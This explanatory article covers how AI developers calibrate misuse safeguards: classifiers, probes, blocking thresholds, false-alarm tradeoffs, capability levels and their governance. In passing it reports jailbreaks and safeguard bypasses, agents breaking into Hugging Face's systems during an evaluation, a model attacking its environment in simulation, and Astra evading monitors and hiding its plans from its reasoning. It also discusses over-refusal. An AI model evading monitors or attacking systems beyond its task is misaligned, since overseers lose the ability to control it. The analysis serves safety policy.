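# How AI developers decide how strong a model's safeguards should be

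## What stands between a model and a request, and the two ways it can fail

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text, and some of what they learn is dangerous. A model that helps a microbiologist with a vaccine can also help someone who wants to grow the pathogen, and a model that finds security flaws in software finds them as readily for attackers as for the software's owners. Developers therefore put *safeguards*, measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help, around their strongest models. Together, the safeguards between a model and its users form a *barrier*. The developer decides how strong to make the barrier. A barrier that is too weak lets dangerous help through, while one that is too strong turns away nurses, students and programmers who meant no harm.

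Developers worry most about models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with attacks on computer systems. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had, though Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was describing its model GPT-6 Astra as able to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

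### One request, layer by layer

Developers usually combine several layers of safeguards that work on different information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this practice among its members in a report on what it calls frontier mitigations. Suppose a programmer pastes in a few thousand lines of code and asks the model to look for security holes. This is a *dual-use request* because the answer would help both an owner who wants to patch the code and an intruder who wants to break in.

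The first layer, account checks, came before the programmer typed anything. When someone opens an account, the developer can check their identity, decide which features the account may use, and reject fraudulent sign-ups. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that the company does all three. The developer learns about the user from these checks, but not about what they ask. The checks add no delay to the request and use hardly any computing. They do reduce privacy, since a check strict enough to stop one person from opening twenty accounts also makes honest users prove who they are.

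Next the text reaches an *input classifier*, a smaller AI system that scores how dangerous a request is. The quickest way to build one is to instruct an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful, but the Forum's report warns that the computing and delay grow with every request. A model trained for the job runs faster and costs less per request, but takes longer to develop. Anthropic trains its own from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model generates thousands of example conversations of both kinds, and the classifier learns from them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing for the first generation of these classifiers, input and output together, at 23.7%.

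If the request passes, the model itself may still decline. Developers train models to refuse by showing them examples of good refusals and by rewarding the answers that human or AI judges prefer. The model has access to the whole conversation, and this layer needs no second system, so it adds almost no computation when a request arrives. However, training can make the model refuse too much, including ordinary medical questions. According to the Forum's report, current methods also change only a model's surface behavior and leave the underlying ability in place, so anyone who gets past the refusal can use that ability.

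An *output classifier* then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway. Because an answer can look harmless without the question that prompted it, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with a single one that reads both sides of the exchange. The new classifier was more robust but increased the safeguards' computation by half. They then cut the computation to far below its original level by using a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes internally. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of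 it to a stronger classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

The checks described so far judge one conversation at a time, so a developer could in principle delete the text as soon as each check is done. But some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated cases can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, none of which need look alarming alone. To catch such cases, developers review stored conversations. Programs that do this can be more accurate than live classifiers because they don't face the same time limits, but they cannot intervene immediately. One technique summarises each conversation and then analyses the summaries for account-level patterns.

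Log review reduces customers' privacy because the developer has to keep their traffic. Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. This overrode earlier agreements to retain nothing, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the model hard to use on those terms. In response, Anthropic plans to let customers hold the logs in their own cloud storage, with a phased rollout from late 2026. Automated monitoring will still run there and send its warnings to the customer's staff.

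Sanctions are the last safeguard. A developer that finds a pattern of abuse can warn the user or close the account. This takes almost no computing and delays nobody, but it happens only after the abuse, and a mistaken ban cuts an honest user off from the whole service instead of one answer. A banned user who wants to come back has to get through the account checks again, which is one reason to have good checks. OpenAI built a similar set of safeguards for Astra. *Path to Astra* describes training to refuse harmful cyber requests, monitoring that can stop suspicious activity, and narrower access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

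### Two errors and one cut-off

A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks those that score above a cut-off chosen by the developer. The system can fail by blocking a harmless request (*over-blocking*, or a false positive) or by letting a dangerous one through (*under-protection*, or a false negative). Dangerous requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap because a security engineer and a thief may type nearly the same sentence. Lowering the cut-off therefore blocks more requests of both kinds, and raising it blocks fewer. As long as the classifier stays the same, changing the cut-off can't reduce both types of error.

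Retraining can involve the same tradeoff. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which affects people like our programmer with the few thousand lines of code.

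A better classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly. One way to improve a classifier is to teach it more about what is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that adding training examples generated from a list of harmless topics improved robustness to attack by over 40%. If the classifier gives harmless requests lower scores, the developer can lower the cut-off for blocking without raising the rate of false alarms.

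Cunningham and colleagues report the fullest comparison. They paid people to attack four versions of the system with eight test questions about weapons. They counted an attack as serious if it drew answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Share of real traffic refused |
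|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier in front of a strong one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe in front of a probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last version does better than the older system on all three counts, which moving a cut-off could not have achieved. The size of the gain is less certain. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious bypasses, so finding one is encouraging but could still be luck. Anthropic also advertises an 87% fall in refusals, measured from the original 2025 system's rate of 0.38%. Compared with the older system as Cunningham and colleagues ran it, refusals fell by about a third. These researchers all work at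 Anthropic, though outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, attacked various versions of the system.

False alarms can fall because a classifier improves or because the developer allows more requests. After Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, the system handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no figure for what it misses, so readers have to take that on trust. A month later, the company reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* acknowledges that part of this drop came from a policy change. Requests to find vulnerabilities, which used to count as correct blocks, are now allowed, though requests to write code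 that exploits them are not.

### When blocking is worth it

So where should the cut-off go? A little algebra gives the basic rule. Let *p* be the chance that a request is malicious, *H* the harm that follows on average from helping a malicious user, and *C* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Answering the request has an expected cost of *pH*. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is the better choice when

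*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Add *pC* to both sides and divide by *C* + *H*, and the condition becomes

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *C* is 1, one unit is the annoyance of one refused user. When *H* is 10,000, the developer should block a request if the chance of malice exceeds about one in 10,000. When *H* is 1,000,000, the cut-off drops to about one in a million. The users are the same in both cases, but the second model can do more damage, so the developer should block some requests that were fine to answer last year. This is the basic reason why a more capable model calls for a wider barrier.

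The rule's cut-off depends only on the ratio of *H* to *C*, and people lose more when a more capable model refuses them. If usefulness grew as fast as danger, the cut-off would stay where it was. The argument for a wider barrier holds only if harm grows faster, which is plausible where the worst case is an epidemic and much less obvious where it is a defaced website. The rule assumes that a refusal prevents the harm, but a determined person may rephrase the request or go to another model. *p* is also hard to estimate, because a classifier's score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of malice unless somebody has checked it against real traffic, and that is difficult when malicious users are rare and don't identify themselves.

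Still, the rule helps show what a safeguard does. Checking a user's identity lowers *p* for those who pass. Developers can also send a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, which they call a *fallback*. This lowers *C*, so they can justify blocking a request when they are less suspicious of it than a flat refusal would require.

### Fifty thousand false alarms

Because malicious users are rare, even a classifier with low error rates can block far more harmless sessions than malicious ones. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions a day, 10 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. On an average day it blocks 9.5 malicious sessions and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 5,300 blocked sessions is malicious.

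Whether the classifier is worth running despite its false alarms depends on *H*. With *C* at 1, blocking 50,000 harmless users a day is a loss of 50,000. If *H* is 1,000, the classifier prevents 9,500 worth of harm a day and the developer should switch it off. If *H* is 10,000, it prevents 95,000 and is worth running. If *H* is 1,000,000, the malicious sessions it misses, which average half a session a day, do 500,000 worth of harm. That is ten times the loss from false alarms, so the developer has reason to consider a lower cut-off. At that value of *H*, a developer with no classifier would be indifferent between answering everyone and closing the service.

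The flag rate in the example is made up, but real ones lie on both sides of it. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.05% of queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Fable 5 at launch, Forrester relays Anthropic's statement that the fallback triggers in under 5% of sessions, which on 10 million sessions could mean up to half a million a day. (A session can contain many queries, so the two rates are further from comparable than they look.)

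Having people read 50,000 flagged sessions a day and release the harmless ones would take more than 500 full-time reviewers, at five minutes per session. Together they would see about ten real cases a day. The Forum's report describes human judgment as harder to exploit than automated checks and recommends it for ambiguous and high-stakes cases. But human review is slow, and it means that strangers read private conversations.

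### Why layers do not simply multiply

If one classifier misses too many malicious requests, a developer can add more, but how much this helps depends on whether they miss the same requests. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of malicious requests. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of malicious requests get past all three. If they all fail on the same requests, the second and third layers add nothing, and 10% get through. Testing each layer separately cannot show where in this hundredfold range the true rate falls.

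Safeguard layers are unlikely to fail independently. Two classifiers trained on the same examples tend to miss the same harmful requests. Attackers make this worse by trying different requests and building on the ones that get through, which steers them towards weaknesses that all the layers share.

An added layer helps when it works differently from the others. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different detectors ranked the same attack attempts and found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. Averaging the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers, although the second classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe. This is presumably because the probe uses the model's internal state while the classifier uses the text. The Forum's report recommends testing safeguards both singly and together,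 because testing each part shows which one is weak, but only testing the whole can reveal a gap between parts that each work as designed.

Independent layers make a barrier harder to get through, but they also increase false alarms. If three layers can each block a request, each wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, the barrier blocks about 1.5% of harmless requests. Anthropic avoids this problem by having the first layer, a probe, escalate suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them. The probe can flag one exchange in twenty because a flag only triggers a second check, and the final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores.

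### What a model adds, and how to measure it

*H* depends on *uplift*, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of causing harm over what they could do without it. *H* is smaller than the full damage of a catastrophe because most people who want to cause one would fail even with help, and a few would succeed anyway. Suppose, again with invented figures, that somebody with a library and a search engine has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a weapon, and a three in 1,000 chance with the model as well. The uplift is two in 1,000, so *H* is two thousandths of the damage the weapon would do. A model can contain a great deal of information about a dangerous subject and give little uplift if all of it is in the textbooks.

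Testing uplift on the public version of a model would mostly measure its tendency to refuse. Developers therefore make a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to answer everything, and test how much it could help a malicious user. The Forum's report describes the related practice of giving outside safety researchers a version with reduced refusal training. The result is closer to an upper limit on the help attackers could get than to a forecast, because bypassing a model's safeguards often makes it less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two known bypasses on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. The gap between those two results worried them because it suggests that attackers can find a bypass that reduces the model's abilities less. Developers' policies compare measurements of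 the unguarded model with *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

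## The case for tying safeguards to capability levels

Under the blocking rule, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*), whoever estimates *H*, the harm from helping a malicious user, largely determines how strong the barrier is. Halving the estimate roughly doubles the cut-off. A developer that estimates *H* in the weeks before a launch can easily see what it would lose by delaying, but must mostly guess at the harm.

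Supporters of capability levels want developers to describe in advance what a model would have to be able to do to count as dangerous, test each new model against that description, and use the result to set the minimum safeguards. If a model meets the description and the safeguards aren't ready, the developer would have to delay the launch, however much money that would cost.

Anthropic (2026) calls these promises conditional, or "if-then", commitments. The company recalls hoping that its policy, first published in September 2023, would lead staff to treat safeguards as a condition for launching a model, and so build them in time. It also hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies, and that if a model crossed a threshold, it could use this as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected to need governments eventually because it doubted that one company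 could build the safeguards for the most capable models alone.

Competitors did follow, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishing broadly similar frameworks within months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The recurring features include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready, and an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities.

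### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2, the baseline, includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. It also includes basic protection against theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because someone who stole them could run the model with no barrier. ASL-3 has stricter protections against both misuse and theft. At first, an ASL described a kind of model as well as the safeguards it needed. Anthropic separated the two in October 2024, according to the version history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Since then, ASLs have described only the safeguards, and capability thresholds have described the abilities that require them.

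The 2024 version, with small amendments, was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out. It required a full assessment when a model's effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements after training had accumulated. If testers couldn't make the case that the model was still well short of a threshold, the stronger safeguards applied, as if the model had crossed it. Staff described the model's abilities in a Capability Report and its safeguards in a Safeguards Report. Before a general release, the safeguards had to withstand intensive *red-teaming*, in which people try to break them. For internal use and for sufficiently trusted customers, access controls and monitoring were enough.

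Version 3.4 of the policy, effective July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one covers AI systems that could automate research. There is no threshold for cyberattacks, so the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 don't correspond to any level in the policy.

Anthropic defines the higher weapons threshold in unusual detail. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to develop new weapons. The company has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The weapon would have to be able to cause a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19.

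Every three to six months, staff write a Risk Report that assesses what danger remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and any resulting release plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission.

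### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to *severe harm*, which the framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

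Each field has two levels. *High* means a model significantly increases an existing danger. *Critical* means it introduces a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". The table compares OpenAI's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks with Anthropic's for weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
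| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded weapons team | Safeguards at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the making of a biological threat without human intervention | Safeguards during development; halt until a Critical standard exists |
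| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Safeguards before release, and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Safeguards during development; halt until a Critical standard exists |

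A new model first goes through automated tests, each with a preset score at which the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel uses the preset scores as a guide, but isn't bound by them, when it decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs closer study, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory trials.

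If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer's staff list the plausible ways releasing it could lead to severe harm. For each, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well those safeguards work, and a level of performance to reach. They can argue that malicious users won't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access won't misuse it. A developer without a strong classifier could therefore rely on vetting its customers carefully.

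The results go into a *Safeguards Report*, along with known weaknesses in the evidence and an assessment of *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The panel then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision and may act without the panel. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

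Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, prescribes less at each threshold. In the third version, from September 2025, Google recommends a level of protection against theft for each "Critical Capability Level" but has no fixed list of safeguards against misuse. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff must prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system's risk stays below a stated level. The safety case must establish how strong the safeguards need to be, and a governance body inside the company must accept it before general release. The frameworks also differ in which risks they cover. Google added harmful manipulation in 2025, the same year OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and left it to other company policies.

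### Claude Opus 4 and the unanswered question

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had reached the threshold for known weapons, and it applied the higher ASL-3 standard anyway. Anthropic presents this partly as a choice, since its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". But by the company's own summary of the rules, it had to apply that standard to any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, which included Opus 4.

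Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but had warned that a model in the near future might. Acting early also let the company develop and test the new safeguards before anyone's safety depended on them. It could still remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It ruled out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3.

The standard's narrow aim was to stop the model from helping people with long, end-to-end projects to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, beyond what they could already do without a language model. Its main target was the *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that makes a model answer a whole field of harmful requests as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic used classifiers to make universal jailbreaks harder to find, paid outsiders who found them, and searched stored conversations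 for any the classifiers had missed. When it discovered one, it planned to generate similar examples and train a new classifier on them.

ASL-3 did not cover other kinds of misuse or bypasses that work only on particular questions. It also did not aim to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic set these limits because the danger it had in mind was a person with modest skills who needs help at every stage of a long project. Such a person would gain little from one answer but could finish the project with a bypass that works for every question.

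Anthropic protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. Two people had to approve access to the weights. The company also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights are so large that, under this limit, a thief would need a long time to copy them and might trigger an alarm first.

On May 14, 2025, shortly before the launch, Anthropic amended the policy so that ASL-3 no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat involved large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak would bring about more easily than a theft. This is a sensible argument about the threat, but Anthropic used it to ease a standard in the same month it first had to meet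 that standard.

The case for tying safeguards to capability levels still looks good here. The rule required people at Anthropic who wanted weaker safeguards for Opus 4 to prove that it was safe. Without the rule, those who wanted ASL-3 would have had to prove that the model was dangerous, which nobody could do. As a result, harmless users faced false alarms, and they would have faced them even if the model turned out not to be dangerous.

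### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which was still in development. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

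Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted before it had a firm answer. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an *agent*, a system that carries out tasks with software tools. OpenAI also told the US government that it would delay the release, a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

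In an accident in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early results on Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

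On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and, starting from an ordinary user's account, took full control of a well-protected operating system.

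To meet the Critical threshold, a model must succeed against "many" well-defended systems or devise new kinds of attack when given a broad goal. OpenAI's published examples concern browsers and one operating system. They make the designation plausible, but OpenAI still had to decide that the evidence was enough, and it describes its conclusion as a judgment based on all of it.

The new safeguards had to guard against both people misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get past refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky, and OpenAI monitors those accounts across conversations. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities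 at first.

OpenAI guards against unrequested actions with classifiers that read the model's reasoning and tool use and can stop a task automatically. It had built a similar system for its own laboratories. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious action, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that the internal system adds 20% to the computing it monitors. Anthropic reports about 1% for its latest misuse classifiers, though the two systems do different jobs.

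OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave the model hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra is less likely to write incriminating plans into its reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI was relying more on monitoring while monitoring was becoming less reliable, and it regards the model's better behaviour as the main protection.

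At launch, OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", including for people who defend computer systems. False alarms might slow or stop legitimate work, even work that did not look related to cybersecurity, especially when an agent ran for a long time. People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might have to review an action before the agent could continue. For companies that connect to the model through their own software, the task would stop. OpenAI did not estimate how often any of this would happen.

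### What the levels leave undecided

Capability levels indicate when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but they are much less clear about how strong those safeguards have to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards state no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), however, presents the same document as setting stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

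Astra's refusal rate illustrates the critic's point. The model refuses 91.5% of the test requests, so it still answers about one in twelve before other safeguards can intervene. The framework gives outsiders no way to tell whether that is good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI's staff are supposed to set a target for each safeguard, but the company hasn't committed to publishing the targets, and its Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards as a whole without a stated limit on the risk.

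Developers reply that precise requirements go out of date. Anthropic found its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid", and it stopped naming tests in advance because its best tests kept changing. If it had promised in 2023 to keep separate classifiers for requests and answers, it could not have moved to the cheaper and more robust system that replaced them. But a policy can specify how well safeguards must perform without prescribing their design. Anthropic comes closer to this when it promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, since outsiders have attacked those and know roughly how hard they are to beat.

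A second weakness is that two levels of safeguards have to cover a very wide range of danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has one set of safeguards suited to an *H* of 1,000 and another suited to 1,000,000, with the harm of a wrongful refusal set at 1. For a model whose *H* is about 30,000, the best cut-off is a one in 30,000 chance of malice. The weaker safeguards would block only above one in 1,000, about thirty times too lenient, while the stronger ones would block above one in a million, about thirty times too strict. Adding levels would narrow the gaps, but developers already struggle to tell which side of a threshold a model is on, and each new level would give them another threshold to dispute.

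In practice, a capability level sets a minimum for safeguards. OpenAI reports strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch between February and September 2026, although each model before Astra counted as High. This is a good answer to the complaint that levels are too coarse. But it also means that much of the safeguards' strength depends on decisions about how far to exceed the minimum, often made close to launch, when supporters of fixed levels trust the developer least.

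The developer also assesses its own compliance. OpenAI's leadership appoints the company's Safety Advisory Group and can reject its recommendations. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and found several lapses. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and tests in one field were not designed to show the safety buffer that the policy required. Anthropic (2026) maintains that none of this posed more than minimal risk, which is probably right. But the company responded to the late tests partly by doubling the time between tests to six months, and to the buffer problem by dropping the fixed buffer, because it could not measure one reliably. Both changes may have been correct, but when a developer can change its rules after failing to meet them, we would still want someone else to assess its compliance.

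OpenAI's handling of Astra is a harder case of the same problem. Its framework calls for a halt to "further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Yet OpenAI delayed only parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still in progress, and the September designation used the 2025 wording.

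OpenAI could fairly answer that until September 1 it had only been unable to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its announcement that day also said that safeguards at this level must robustly prevent people from using Astra for the attacks named in the threshold, and must quickly contain harmful actions by the model itself. But OpenAI declared that Astra met these requirements in the same post, two days before release.

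Both companies have built in some outside pressure. Anthropic must show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. It also pays for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, though not of whether its decisions were good. It must commission a full outside review of the risk assessment if a report covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold and omits information an outside safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of all or part of any report, though that review may be private.

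With both Opus 4 and Astra, a company took on burdensome precautions because it could not show that the model was below a threshold, and the written policy gave people inside the company a reason to insist on them. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security requirements brought significant costs and delays to its research. Still, neither case tested the promise to hold a model back for long, since Opus 4 launched with its new safeguards and Astra came out 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI has since held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which looks like a more demanding test. But *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) connects that delay to safety standards that now include safety cases and stronger evidence of how a model behaves, so the delay can't be credited to capability levels alone.

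### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

The strongest evidence against fixed levels comes from Anthropic, which introduced them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, in earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, in which it no longer makes this promise unconditionally.

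Anthropic says its capability thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and developers release stronger models before such trials end. Anthropic could respond to this "zone of ambiguity" by adding safeguards to its own models, as it had with Opus 4, but it could not use such ambiguous evidence to persuade anyone else. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped.

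It had also become uncertain whether Anthropic could keep the promise. The company had met ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but it had left the higher levels largely undefined, and some of the protections it had in mind for them might be impossible for a single company to provide. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that no security currently possible would stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected the idea because it would have defeated the purpose.

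Version 3 instead separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces fixed lists of future safeguards with a requirement for strong arguments that the risk is under control. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, which depend partly on what its rivals are doing. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

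For models at the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic still commits to safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. Its retreat concerns the higher levels, where the harm would be greatest and a binding promise would matter most. Anthropic also revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company can hardly bind itself in advance to a threshold that it has to revise every few months, even for good reasons.

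The argument for tying safeguards to capability levels holds up best where a developer can describe the capability clearly and already knows how to build the safeguards. Classifiers against known weapons met both conditions in 2025, and Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop them. The less a developer understands a danger, the less a level fixed in advance can do beyond forcing the developer to stop and make an argument.

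### What the law adds

Governments have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the most serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the accompanying Code of Practice, under which they write a safety framework, define tiers of risk and state which risks they will accept. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds and safeguards. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. None of these laws sets how strong a classifier must be, so developers still choose the standard, but they can no longer quietly abandon one they have published under the law. It is less clear how far this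 applies to the policies described above, because both companies keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to address the Californian and European rules, and states there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and may go beyond what the law requires. Promises that appear only in the voluntary document may therefore still depend on the company's willingness to keep them.

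## The case for estimating the risk that remains

When OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, it still had to decide whether refusing 91.5% of a set of test requests was good enough. Capability levels don't specify how effective safeguards must be. Some researchers therefore want developers to estimate the residual risk as expected harm per year, and to strengthen the safeguards until the estimate falls below a limit they set beforehand.

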